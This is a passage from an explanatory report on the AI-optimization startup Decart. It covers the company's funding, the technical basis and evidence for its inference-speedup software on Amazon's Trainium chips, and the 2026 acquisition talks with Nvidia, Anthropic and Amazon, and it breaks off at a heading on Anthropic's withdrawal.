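# Amazon's 2026 talks to buy the AI startup Decart, and the agreement that followed

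## What Decart is and how it was funded, 2023 to May 2026

Decart is an Israeli artificial intelligence company that makes software for running AI models faster and more cheaply. It also builds its own video models. On October 11, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart for about $7 billion (*Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). On November 23, Amazon announced that it would hire Decart's founders and research team and acquire the technology behind its optimization software. Bloomberg's sources put the price at about $7.5 billion, and the purchase excludes Decart's AI models (Deutscher, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, 2026). Decart was then three years old and had never published a revenue figure.

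### Founders and staff

Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev met in mid-2021 in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's technology-intelligence corps, and registered Decart in September 2023. Shah's *Decart*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, gives the fullest account of the two. Leitersdorf, the chief executive, earned three computer science degrees, including a doctorate at 23, at the Technion, Israel's leading technical university, and then did postdoctoral research in Singapore. Shalev, the chief product officer, is about ten years older and grew up in an ultra-Orthodox household in Bnei Brak. He studied accounting while working as a butcher's assistant, joined the army at 23, and spent 13 years in Unit 8200, where he built and led large AI infrastructure projects.

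The third founder is Dean's younger brother, Orian Leitersdorf. Early press coverage named only two founders, and *Musk's "wow" and $7.5 billion from Amazon* (Shahaf and Lior, 2026), a Hebrew profile on the news site ynet, says Orian joined later. By 2026 Decart's investors were calling him a co-founder. He broke Dean's record as the Technion's youngest doctoral graduate. Jacobs gives his age at the time as 21 in *The World Model Infrastructure Layer*, a post by the lead investor in Decart's latest round, while Shah gives it as 22.

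Decart's main research team is in Tel Aviv. The company also has an office in New York and a research center in San Francisco led by Kfir Aberman, formerly of Google and Snap. Many of the engineers come from Unit 8200 and similar units and specialize in programming close to the hardware. Shahaf and Lior write that these people helped attract buyers.

Published counts of Decart's staff range from about 100 to "hundreds". Assaf Gilead wrote of "hundreds of employees" in Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), but Gilead's Hebrew article a few hours later, *Amazon buys Decart and about 100 employees are on their way to becoming millionaires* (2026), gave about 100. Startupim's undated directory entry, *Decart*, lists 112, and Shah's profile, updated in August 2026, gives 133. Shah's figure is probably the best, since it is exact and comes from a dated page. The counts of 100 and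 112 are not far from it, so "hundreds" looks like a mistake.

### The software and the models

Training builds an AI model by having a computer process huge amounts of text, images or video and adjust the model's internal numbers until the output is good enough. Inference is running the finished model each time a user asks a question or requests a picture. A company pays for most of a model's training before the model has any customers, while inference costs grow with use.

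Both kinds of work run on AI chips, which do large numbers of simple calculations at once. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google makes an alternative called the TPU, and Amazon makes one called Trainium. Few companies own enough of these chips, so most rent them from a cloud provider, a business that runs data centers and sells computing time over the internet. Amazon's cloud provider is Amazon Web Services (AWS).

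Decart's older line of business is the Decart Optimization Stack, or DOS, which makes AI models run faster on a given chip and easier to move to another. Developers normally have to tune a model separately for each type of chip, which can take months. Decart says this takes a few weeks with DOS, according to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026). DOS works on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and customers license it to run in their existing data centers. Shah writes that Decart was already selling these licenses to cloud providers and AI labs before it announced itself publicly, and used the money to pay for research on its models.

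Decart's other line of business is those models. Oasis, released on October 31, 2024, generates an interactive world. The first version imitated the video game Minecraft. Decart trained it on recordings of people playing, and it generated each new frame in response to a player's keystrokes and mouse movements, without a conventional game engine. The free demo drew about a million users in three days. Oasis 3, from June 2026, simulates driving scenes. Decart sells access to developers of self-driving cars, who want to rehearse situations too rare or too dangerous to film. In testing, a New York street gradually turned into a generic Western city, and cars passed through objects they should have hit.

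Lucy edits live video from a camera, so a shopper could see themselves in a different coat or a streamer could appear as a cartoon character. Decart released Lucy's forerunner, Mirage, in mid-2025 and Lucy 2 in January 2026. Decart calls both Lucy and Oasis "world models", a loose term for systems that generate an environment and keep it going as a user acts on it.

The public knew Decart for its models. When news of Amazon's interest came out, The Straits Times described the company only by Lucy and Oasis and didn't mention DOS. Shah writes that by August 2026, DOS was reportedly the capability acquirers were pricing. The agreement with Amazon covers DOS but not the models. Decart had also shifted its emphasis to DOS. In November 2026 its home page opened with DOS, advertising "up to 100× more performance" from chips that customers already have, and listed the models further down.

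This was nearly the reverse of the founders' original plan. In Ynetnews' profile *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia*, published when investors valued Decart at $500 million, the founders explained that they were building an app for a billion users instead. In December 2024 Leitersdorf talked of creating a "kilocorn", a company worth a trillion dollars, and had no interest in a quick sale. Under this plan, the efficiency software was mainly meant to make the app affordable. About half of the investors the founders met for their first large round praised the technology but said they could not see what the final product was.

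### Five rounds of funding

A startup like Decart funds its growth by selling new shares to investors in rounds, conventionally called seed, then Series A, B and C. Each sale implies a valuation, or a price for the whole company. In August 2025, investors paid Decart $100 million for new shares at a valuation of $3.1 billion, including the new money, so they received about 3.2% of the company. Because a valuation is based on the sale of only part of a company, it can be well above or below what a buyer would pay for all of it.

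Shah lists five rounds up to May 2026:

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Before the seed round | $3 million | Not named | Not published |
| October 2024 | Seed | $21 million | Sequoia Capital, Zeev Ventures | Just over $100 million |
| December 2024 | Series A | $32 million | Benchmark | $500 million |
| August 2025 | Series B | $100 million | Sequoia Capital, Benchmark, Zeev Ventures | $3.1 billion |
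| May 2026 | Series C | $300 million | Radical Ventures | Nearly $4 billion |

Most of the rise in Decart's valuation came early. It rose about fivefold in the two months between the seed round and the Series A, when the Oasis demo went viral, and about sixfold over the next eight months. *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* (Garfinkle, 2025) presented the August 2025 round as a bet on "real-time creative AI", meaning its models. Between then and May 2026, the valuation rose by less than a third. Amazon's reported $7.5 billion, six months later, is nearly double the May figure.

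The May figure is slightly uncertain because Decart did not announce a valuation. "Nearly $4 billion" comes from press reports and the data firm PitchBook. An earlier report, Globes' *Nvidia invests about $100m in Israel AI co Decart*, put the valuation at $4.5 billion, but later coverage, including Globes' own, used the lower figure.

Decart's five funding rounds add up to $456 million, which agrees with its May announcement that it had raised "over $450 million to date". Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon in talks with AI startup Decart over possible $7B acquisition*, gave the total as over $400 million, which is correct but less precise. Startupim's total of $453 million seems to omit the small round of December 2023, since the other four add up to exactly that.

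Reports also disagree about whether Amazon was among the shareholders. Israel National News' *Israeli startup Decart raises $300 million in funding round* described the May round as "backed by NVIDIA and Amazon", and other outlets wrote that Amazon "joined" the round as a strategic customer, which could easily be read as an investment. Decart's announcement lists the new investors as Nvidia, Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and the venture arms of Adobe, Toyota and eBay, alongside Radical Ventures as the lead and the returning backers. It lists Amazon separately, as one of Decart's "strategic customers". Jacobs, whose firm led the round and who took a seat on Decart's board, likewise calls Amazon "an early anchor API customer across multiple product lines". (An API lets one company's software use another's.) Both statements describe Amazon as a customer and technical partner, and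 neither describes it as a shareholder.

Nvidia owned shares in Decart, even though DOS makes it easier to stop using Nvidia's chips. After all five funding rounds, the founders together still held about 64% of the stock.

### Customers and revenue

In May 2026 Decart described its revenue as "significant" and attributed it to DOS licenses with cloud providers, AI labs and the largest data-center operators. The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M to put a real-time world model* noted at the time that Decart had disclosed neither its current rate of revenue nor the names of the large cloud companies licensing DOS. Amazon is the only large cloud provider that Decart names as a customer, and the public statements do not separate what Amazon paid for DOS from what it paid for the models.

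Outside estimates of Decart's revenue differ widely. Shah puts it at $1 million to $10 million around the time of the August 2025 round. Technion's *Meet The First AI Unicorn In Israel!* (2025), a university notice that summarizes an article in the Israeli business daily Calcalist, reports that the DOS business alone was by then bringing in "tens of millions of dollars". Neither shows where its number comes from. Investors in August 2025 valued Decart at about 310 to 3,100 times revenue if Shah's range is right, but at about 100 times if revenue was, for example, $30 million.

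By mid-2025 Decart had reportedly spent less than $10 million of the $153 million it had raised by then, and Shah infers that license contracts were covering most of its operating costs. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that the DOS contracts were real and paid promptly. It doesn't help much in choosing between the two estimates, because how much of its funding a startup spends depends on its costs as well as its sales, and Decart has published neither.

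The models probably earned less. Oasis was free to play. Developers can pay to use Lucy, and the live version of Lucy 2.5 has a list price of $0.02 per second, or $72 an hour. Decart says it can cut the cost of generating video to $0.25 an hour, far below that price, though Shah does not tie the claim to a particular model. More than 100,000 developers had built something on Decart's models by June 2026, but it is unknown how many were paying. JRJ's September 2026 commentary, *Anthropic abandons $6 billion Decart acquisition* (2026), held that the graphics and game models had yet to produce steady income and that Oasis was closer to a technical demonstration than a mature product. It cited no accounts, but the judgment is consistent with Decart crediting its revenue to DOS.

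As a private company, Decart has not had to publish its accounts. A prospective buyer normally sees them during due diligence, the inspection of a company's technology, finances and legal position before a binding commitment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carried out due diligence on Decart in late summer 2026 and then dropped its bid of about $6 billion.

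## How Decart's software speeds up AI models, and its 2025 work on Amazon's chips

Decart sells DOS as a way to get more work out of chips a customer already has. This is usually possible because AI models rarely run near a chip's rated speed, the number of simple calculations it could do per second if its calculation units never stopped. The units stop often, usually to wait for data.

### Why chips run below their rated speed

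A chip runs an AI model by combining the model's parameters, which are numbers set in training, with the user's data in a long series of steps. A large model's parameters don't fit beside the calculation units, so the chip keeps them in separate memory and fetches the ones it needs for each step. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch them.

This puts a simple lower limit on the time *t* that a step takes:

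$$t \geq \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{W}\right)$$

Here *F* is the number of calculations in the step, *P* is the chip's peak speed, *B* is the number of bytes the chip has to move to or from memory, and *W* is its memory bandwidth. A chip can move data and calculate at the same time, so the step takes at least as long as the slower of the two.

Amazon's Trainium3 chip has a peak speed of 2.52 quadrillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, Deutscher reports. It has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4.9 TB per second, according to GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart's software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026). Suppose one of these chips runs a language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, for a single user. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read all 70 GB of parameters and do about 140 billion calculations, one multiplication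 and one addition per parameter. The calculations take at least 0.056 milliseconds, but the reading takes at least 14.3 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't produce more than about 70 tokens per second, and doubling the speed of its calculation units wouldn't raise that limit, because they are busy only about 0.4% of the time.

The usual solution is to serve many users at once, so that the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. On these figures, about 257 users would keep the calculation units fully busy. The real number is higher because the chip also has to fetch a record of each user's conversation. If the conversations are long enough, the units may never be fully busy.

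Moving between the steps of a model's calculation also takes time. Each step needs its own kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular chip. The chip has to start each kernel, and an ordinary kernel reads its input from memory and writes its result back, even if the next kernel needs that result immediately. Some steps involve so little calculation that the reading and writing take longer.

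Large models also need several chips working together. Amazon sells Trainium3 in systems of up to 144 chips (Amazon, 2025). Developers typically give each chip part of a step, and the chips exchange partial results before they continue. A chip that finishes early waits for the slowest one, and all of them wait while data travels between them.

Live video adds a deadline, because each frame must be finished before the next is due. Orian Leitersdorf, a co-founder of Decart and its chief scientist, described the problem in December 2025 at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference, according to Kazuya's machine transcript in *Break through AI performance and cost barriers with AWS Trainium*. Lucy makes each frame by starting with random noise and cleaning it up in several passes, each of which runs the whole model. It also uses stored data from earlier frames to keep the picture consistent. A chatbot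 provider can hold a request briefly and process it with others, but someone on a live video call would notice the wait.

### The main remedies

Engineers have several standard ways to reduce the waiting. One is "kernel fusion", which merges several kernels into one. Suppose that three consecutive steps each read 100 MB from memory and write 100 MB back. As separate kernels they move 600 MB, which takes at least 0.12 milliseconds on Trainium3. A merged kernel does the same calculations but reads the input once and writes only the final result, so it moves 200 MB and needs about 0.04 milliseconds.

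Using numbers with fewer bits also speeds up a model. At the same re:Invent session, Colin Brace, a vice president at Amazon's chip-design arm Annapurna Labs, said that developers train models with numbers of 16 bits or more but can run the finished model on smaller ones without losing accuracy. Halving the size of the numbers halves the data to fetch, and Trainium3 also calculates faster with smaller numbers. In the example above, 16-bit parameters would fill 140 of the chip's 144 GB of memory and raise the minimum time per token to 28.6 milliseconds. Deutscher writes that AWS's compiler for Trainium already compresses models this way. Rounding can make a model's output worse, though, so a claimed speedup means little unless the quality stayed the same.

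Another remedy is to avoid main memory. Chips have a small amount of very fast memory, called SRAM, right beside the calculation units. Leitersdorf said that slow access to main memory had been one of Decart's biggest problems on earlier hardware. Trainium has a few large cores with a lot of SRAM each, so Decart could keep Lucy's intermediate results there from start to finish. Amazon took this idea further with Trainium3SR, a version of the chip announced at re:Invent in December 2026 that relies on SRAM to generate text with little delay, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*.

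Finally, chips can exchange data while they calculate. Trainium has separate units for communication, so transfers between chips don't have to interrupt calculation. Leitersdorf said that Decart used this to keep the exchanges from adding any delay to Lucy. The chip needs work that doesn't depend on the data in transit, so developers have to order the steps carefully. Brace said that a new switch in the Trainium3 systems also makes one common type of exchange up to six times quicker and another up to twice as quick.

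None of these methods is unique to Decart, and other companies' results suggest what they normally achieve. At another re:Invent session, *End-to-end foundation model lifecycle on AWS Trainium*, AWS staff showed a hand-written kernel that sped up a model's attention modules, the parts that relate each token to the others, by 50%. Joe Rowell, an engineer at the AI developer Poolside, said that Poolside normally uses hand-written Trainium kernels for "the last 10% of performance". Both gains are much smaller than those Decart advertises, probably mostly because of different starting points, since Rowell begins with code that already runs reasonably well.

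### What Decart has disclosed about DOS

Decart has described DOS only in outline. Its product page, *DOS*, places the software between the model and the chip, where it tunes "the kernels, compilers and runtime". A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, and a runtime manages the work while the model runs. In May 2026 Decart said that DOS also includes its own compilers and "hardware-aware model design", which means designing the model to suit the chip. Deutscher adds that Lucy 2.5, a model Decart developed with DOS, uses kernel fusion, but finds it unclear whether DOS is meant to replace the compilers that chip makers supply. Decart has not explained how its compilers work or how much of the tuning its engineers do by hand.

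Leitersdorf's talk is the most detailed technical account, though it covers Lucy rather than DOS. In Kazuya's transcript, Leitersdorf gives much of the credit to two Amazon tools, the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) and a profiler. NKI is a language for writing Trainium kernels that gives programmers direct control of the hardware, and the profiler shows what each part of the chip is doing at every moment. Decart's engineers studied the hardware, worked out how best to lay out the model on it, implemented that layout directly in NKI, and used the profiler to find where the chip was still idle.

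This sounds like skilled manual work. DOS may have automated parts of it, then or later, but the speed Decart reached on Trainium probably depended a lot on its engineers, whom Amazon is also hiring.

Decart's product page advertises "the same model running faster", but Decart said in May 2026 that it had adapted Lucy's design to take full advantage of Trainium. It could do this because it owned the model and was still developing it. A customer with a finished model would have to retrain it to get that part of the gain.

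### Why moving a model takes months

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming toolkit, and run them on Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's software. CUDA comes with many kernels that programmers have tuned over years. These kernels don't run on Trainium or Google's TPU, so models moved to those chips need new ones.

A direct translation usually isn't good enough, because the chips are built differently. A GPU spreads its work over many small processors, each with little fast memory of its own, while Trainium has a few large cores. A good way to divide a calculation on a GPU can therefore be a poor one on Trainium. Developers have to divide the work again, both within each chip and between chips, and then check that the model still gives the same results. Few programmers can do this well, although AI agents have begun to write kernels.

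Until recently, it was hard even to get a model running on Trainium. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, describe the older link between PyTorch and Trainium, which collected a model's operations to run later instead of running each one immediately. It also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for spreading a model over many chips. Researchers had to add special markers throughout their code and in effect relearn how to write a training program. The link relied on XLA, the compiler technology Google developed and uses for its TPUs, so developers who moved PyTorch models to TPUs had many of the same problems.

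Amazon has since made this part easier. *Amazon acquires Decart's DOS optimization stack* (Lu, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that in October 2026 Amazon released TorchNeuron, free software that lets existing PyTorch code run on Trainium after a single configuration change. Chen and Patel, who had been trying out Trainium3 for a couple of weeks, liked the new approach but ran into bugs and thought it was still "nowhere close" to CUDA's maturity.

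TorchNeuron mainly gets models to run. Making them run fast is a separate problem, as GeekRadar points out, and DOS addresses it. The largest users solve the speed problem themselves. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Trainium with entirely custom-made kernels, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

Decart claims that DOS cuts the tuning from months to a few weeks, SiliconANGLE reported in May 2026, which would meet a real customer need. But the report gives no example of a customer's model that was moved in that time, so the only support for the claim is Decart's own word. The best-documented case is Decart's work on its own model, Lucy, which took longer. By December 2025 Decart had been working on Lucy's performance on Amazon's chips "for months", first on Trainium2 and then on Trainium3, according to TechBriefly's *Decart partners with AWS to boost real-time video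 AI capabilities* (2025). This doesn't refute the claim, because Decart was learning to use two new chips, one of them unreleased, and DOS may have improved a lot by the following May.

### The 2025 work on Trainium

AWS offered Decart early access to its Trainium chips in 2025 after meeting the startup's founders, according to *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart* (Dina, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Decart's Lucy model reached up to 40 frames per second on Trainium2, and the company then aimed for up to 100 on Trainium3.

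Few others could have tested the new chip at that point. Amazon had only recently installed Trainium3 in "a few data centers" when it put the chip on sale on December 2, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025). Decart announced its partnership with AWS that week at re:Invent, where Lucy ran live on Trainium3. During his talk, Orian Leitersdorf turned his live image into a lizard and then an anime character, then put himself in a tuxedo. The video was choppy, which he blamed on the conference Wi-Fi.

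Dean Leitersdorf told the Wall Street Journal that Decart's video had previously dissolved into noise after 1.5 to 2 seconds, and that Trainium had allowed it to run a bigger, smarter model that didn't fail so quickly. This is plausible, since a faster chip can run a bigger model in the time available for one frame. But Orian attributed the longer videos to a training method Decart had found, which limits how much small errors in each frame build up in later ones. Both explanations may be right, but then the longer videos aren't evidence of the chip's speed alone.

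The best-known result from this work compares the speed and cost of generating video with Lucy on Trainium3 and on GPUs. It comes from a customer testimonial by Dean Leitersdorf that AWS published. He wrote that in "early testing" Trainium produced up to four times as many frames per second as "top GPUs" and was twice as cost-efficient. He also wrote that latency, the time taken to process a frame, fell from 40 milliseconds to 10.

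In its launch announcement for Trainium3, Amazon left out "early testing" and "up to", writing that Decart was "achieving 4x faster frame generation at half the cost of GPUs". Its summary of the conference changed this to "4x faster inference". CTech's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon's AI future* likewise reported that the model was running four times faster on the new chip.

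Leitersdorf claimed twice as many frames per dollar. Amazon's version is also easy to misread as claiming eight times as many, because that is what you would get from four times as many frames per hour on hardware that costs half as much per hour.

At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives about every 33 milliseconds. If processing takes 40 milliseconds, a system that handles one frame at a time manages only 25 frames per second and falls steadily further behind the camera. Working on several frames at once would let it keep up, but each frame would still come out at least 40 milliseconds late. If processing takes 10 milliseconds, about 23 are left before the next frame arrives. Other work, such as compressing the video and sending it to the viewer, adds to the delay, and GeekRadar notes that Decart gave no figure for the total time between a person moving and a viewer seeing it.

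Leitersdorf didn't say what hardware took 40 milliseconds. GeekRadar treats both figures as results on Trainium. A GPU seems more likely for the slower one, because his sentence compares Trainium with GPUs and Lucy had already reached 40 frames per second on Trainium2, or one frame every 25 milliseconds. The drop in latency and the rise in throughput may be the same result, since both are fourfold. One frame every 40 milliseconds is 25 frames per second, and one every 10 milliseconds is 100 frames per second.

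Decart's later figures for Lucy's response time are higher, at under 30 milliseconds in May 2026 and under 40 on its DOS page. They may cover more of the process than the 10-millisecond figure did.

### How strong the evidence is

All published performance figures for Decart's software come from Decart or Amazon, which had a new chip to sell and later agreed to buy the technology. Most of the figures were published without a stated baseline.

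| Claim | Who made it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 times the frames, twice the cost efficiency on Trainium3 | Dean Leitersdorf, on AWS's page | "Top GPUs", not named |
| 40 milliseconds per frame reduced to 10 | Dean Leitersdorf, on AWS's page | Not stated |
| Over 80% utilization with Lucy 2 | Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs | The chip's peak speed |
| 30 times the frames per second on Trainium | Decart | "Baseline", not defined |
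| 8 times the tokens per second on TPU | Decart | "Baseline", not defined |
| Over 1,600 tokens per second | Decart | "Industry average" of about 200 |
| Up to 100 times the performance | Decart | Chips that customers "already run" |

The fourfold gain mainly compares chips and doesn't show what DOS adds. In his talk, Orian Leitersdorf said that Lucy 2, which Decart had not yet released, ran twice as fast on Trainium3 as on Trainium2, and twice as fast on Trainium2 as on the best GPUs. The whole difference would come from the hardware if Decart's engineers had tuned the model equally well for all three chips, but some would come from their tuning if they had spent more effort on Trainium. Decart hasn't said which GPU it used or how well it had tuned the model for it. GeekRadar adds that too little is known about the video's resolution and quality, or how Decart grouped the work, for anyone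 to repeat the test.

If Trainium3 produced four times as many frames as the GPU setup but only twice as many per dollar, the Trainium setup cost twice as much per hour. This is odd, because Amazon markets Trainium as the cheaper choice. Perhaps Decart compared a group of Trainium chips with a smaller number of GPUs, or took the two figures from different tests.

The utilization figure is more informative. It is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs, so it can't exceed 100%. Orian Leitersdorf reported 80% in December 2025, and in May 2026 Bshara, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, said that Lucy 2 exceeded this. Bshara is in a good position to know, but he isn't disinterested. The transcript suggests that Leitersdorf was talking about training, while Bshara didn't say whether he meant training or inference. It's also unclear which peak speed they used,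 and this affects the percentage because a chip's rating is higher for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones. And 80% may not be unusual for this chip, as Amazon says that Trainium can sustain it over long training runs in general.

Utilization also helps make sense of Decart's largest claims. If DOS made a model 30 times faster by raising a chip's utilization to 80%, utilization must have started below 3%. A hundredfold gain would require a start below 1%. Such low figures are possible for a model just moved to a new chip, or for one serving a single user. But if a customer's chips already run at 40% of their peak, better utilization alone can't make them more than 2.5 times faster. Any further gain must come from smaller number formats or changes to the model. The claim of "up to 100×" may therefore be true for some badly tuned model but of little use to most customers.

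It is also uncertain how far a gain on live video carries over to large language models. A video model processes the many small patches of a frame together, so the chip can use each parameter many times after fetching it, which makes high utilization possible. A language model writes one token at a time for each user. In the earlier example with 70 billion parameters, at least 206 people would have to use the chip at once before it could reach 80% utilization, however good the software was. Keeping intermediate results in SRAM would also help less, because parameters make up nearly all of the data the chip fetches. Decart's methods should carry over better to training and to reading a user's prompt, where a language model processes many tokens together.

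For language models, Decart's DOS page gives a speed of 1,500 tokens per second on gpt-oss 120b, an open model from OpenAI, without naming the chip. This is plausible because the model uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, at roughly half a byte each. A single Trainium3 chip could read that much in about half a millisecond, which would allow almost 2,000 tokens per second. But the small number of parameters used also means that much of the speed comes from OpenAI's design rather than Decart's software. The "industry average" of 200 tokens per second doesn't show how much the software adds, because Decart doesn't say which models and chips the average covers.

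AWS has also published a test of Trainium3 on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. NAND Research's *AWS Releases Trainium3, Teases Trainium4* reports that response times were four times shorter than on Trainium2. That isn't a comparison with GPUs, so it doesn't support Decart's fourfold result.

Nobody outside Decart and Amazon appears to have published a measurement of DOS. When Trainium3 came out, Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025) noted that even Amazon's claim of better performance for the money had not yet been tested against rival chips. On December 4, 2026, Xie and colleagues provided independent evidence for that claim, reporting that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark for inference. This result makes Decart's statement about cost more plausible, but it measures the chip rather than DOS. Yotta Labs, another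 company that speeds up image and video models, has measured its own software on Trainium2, Trainium3 and two Nvidia GPUs, so outsiders can run this kind of comparison. To find out what DOS adds, someone would have to run the same model on the same chip with and without it, and check that the output was equally good.

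## Nvidia's early interest and Anthropic's abandoned $6 billion bid, up to September 2026

Decart was negotiating a sale within three months of its May 2026 funding round. Two Israeli business papers first reported the talks on August 10, and both linked them to Nvidia, which had bought shares in the May round.

### The talks with Nvidia

Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) estimated the offers at about $5 billion and suggested that one of them came from Nvidia. Calcalist's *Israeli AI startup Decart nearing $6 billion sale, Musk's SpaceX circling* reported that Decart had negotiated with Nvidia first and that the two were close to an agreement when another large company made an offer, which the founders decided to pursue. Calcalist expected a sale at $6 billion to $7 billion, possibly within a week. It couldn't name the new bidder, though its sources guessed Elon Musk's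 SpaceX, and it said Amazon and the cloud company Nebius were also interested.

Neither paper dated the talks with Nvidia. They probably took place mostly in June and July, since Nvidia's investment became public on May 18 and Calcalist wrote in August that the negotiations had gone on "until recently".

Nobody has published the price Nvidia offered, and accounts conflict on whether it was higher or lower than rival offers. On August 10 Calcalist wrote that Nvidia's talks with Decart collapsed after higher offers emerged. IntelliNews' *Anthropic joins race to acquire Israel's Decart AI for $6bn* (2026) repeated this and added that the talks had been exclusive. But on August 16 Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal* reported that Nvidia was believed to have offered more than Anthropic, and Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) later stated this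 as fact.

Both versions could be true if Nvidia raised its offer after Anthropic appeared. Someone on Decart's side may also have exaggerated Nvidia's bid, because Decart was still negotiating with Anthropic in mid-August and a rumor of a better offer would have helped. There is better evidence for the talks than for the price, since both papers reported the talks and kept to that account for months, but all of the reporting relies on unnamed sources. Decart declined to comment to Calcalist, and neither company responded to Globes.

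Nvidia had an obvious use for Decart's technology. Globes compared Decart with Run:ai and Deci AI, two Israeli companies that Nvidia bought in 2024, and pointed to Decart's methods for speeding up language models. Such methods help Nvidia defend its prices, because a GPU that does more work per hour is worth more to customers. Owning Decart would also have let Nvidia decide whether DOS kept supporting Amazon's and Google's chips. No report attributes that motive to Nvidia, but a rival bidder that used those chips would have had to consider the risk of losing that support.

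Some people who knew Decart doubted that anyone would buy it. Globes' market sources cited its low sales and change of product focus, and thought its engineers would interest a buyer more than its products.

### Anthropic's offer

On August 13, Bloomberg identified the other bidder as Anthropic, which was in talks to buy Decart for $6 billion, according to people familiar with the matter (Doan, Gould and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion*). The sources cautioned that the talks could still fail. Decart's staff would join Anthropic's "inference and performance organization", which works on running its Claude models efficiently. Bloomberg didn't report what would happen to Lucy and Oasis, though one source saw Decart's ability to alter live video instantly as a sign that its infrastructure engineers were very good.

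Both companies declined to comment. Musk called the report that SpaceX wanted Decart "fake news". Calcalist's *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion* noted the denial but added that sources involved in the negotiations had insisted SpaceX was interested. The most recent public remarks by Dean Leitersdorf that Bloomberg quoted were from a conference in Paris in July, where he talked about live streaming and simulating the physical world and said, "I really can't imagine being in any other market."

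On August 16 Calcalist put the price at about $7 billion, mostly in Anthropic shares. It reported that the two sides were exchanging advanced drafts of a contract, that Decart had hired the investment bank Catalyst to advise it, and that signing could come the next month. The price reports up to then compare as follows with the May valuation of about $4 billion:

| Date | Source | Bidder | Price | Premium over May |
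|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Globes | Several, probably including Nvidia | About $5 billion | 25% |
| August 10 | Calcalist | Not named | $6 billion to $7 billion | 50% to 75% |
| August 13 | Doan and colleagues | Anthropic | About $6 billion | 50% |
| August 16 | Calcalist | Anthropic | About $7 billion | 75% |

Calcalist said a $7 billion price represented a premium of roughly 50%, which is an arithmetic error. The difference between the $6 billion and $7 billion figures may only reflect how each source valued the shares. Later reports of the bid mostly used Bloomberg's figure.

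Payment in shares helps explain why the founders might have turned down a higher offer from Nvidia. *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation in its latest private funding round at around $965 billion. Investors expected it to list on the stock market within weeks at about $2 trillion. If the contract had priced the shares at the private valuation, $6 billion of them would have been worth about $12.4 billion at the expected listing price. CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, also wrote on August 23 that a listing could make the deal far more valuable to Decart's owners. No one has reported what price per share the two sides discussed, so the size of this gain is a guess.

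The purchase would have been Anthropic's largest by a wide margin. Colliander (2026) wrote in *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup*, an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid, that Anthropic's biggest known deal until then was $400 million for a team of fewer than ten people, or more than $40 million per person. At $6 billion for about 100 people, Decart would have cost about $60 million per person, so the offer was less unusual per person than in total.

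### Why Anthropic would want such software

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and Amazon is its main cloud and training partner, according to Sacra's *Anthropic's $7B MatX Interest*. Buying from several suppliers gives Anthropic more chips than any one could provide, and more bargaining power. But each new version of Claude may need tuning for three kinds of chip, and again when a supplier releases a new generation. Work also stays on the chips it was tuned for, even if others are idle or cheaper.

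DOS works on all three kinds. If it performed as Decart claims, Anthropic could move a model to a new chip sooner and shift work between suppliers more freely. Bloomberg's source emphasized a simpler benefit, that Anthropic's existing chips could handle more demand. This matters most when a company has more customers than it can serve, because new data centers take a long time to build, while the company can install better software on its existing chips right away.

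A rough calculation shows how small a gain could justify the price. If a company spends *C* a year on computing, and better software lets each chip do a fraction *g* more work, then the company can do the same work for less and save:

$$S = C \cdot \frac{g}{1+g}$$

If *C* is $20 billion, a gain of 11% would save about $2 billion a year and cover a $6 billion purchase in three years. A gain of 3% would save about $580 million a year and cover the price in about ten. These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation ignores salaries and the cost of installing the software. Savings on this scale could still make Decart worth billions to a very large user of chips, even while Decart's own sales were small.

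The value of DOS to Anthropic, though, depends on how much it improves on what Anthropic's engineers could achieve without Decart. Anthropic already writes its own kernels for Trainium, so Decart's advertised speedups are a poor guide to that improvement. A startup with badly tuned models might gain much more from DOS but would spend far less on chips.

In early August, Anthropic said it was also hiring its own engineers to work on custom chips and on making Claude run faster, Calcalist reported. Later that month, a Reuters report carried by Euronext said Anthropic was expanding its chip-design team, would keep using several suppliers, and was in talks with MatX, a chip startup. A chip of its own would have given Anthropic a fourth kind to write software for, which made Decart's engineers more useful, but its growing engineering team also made it better able to do without Decart.

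### The withdrawal

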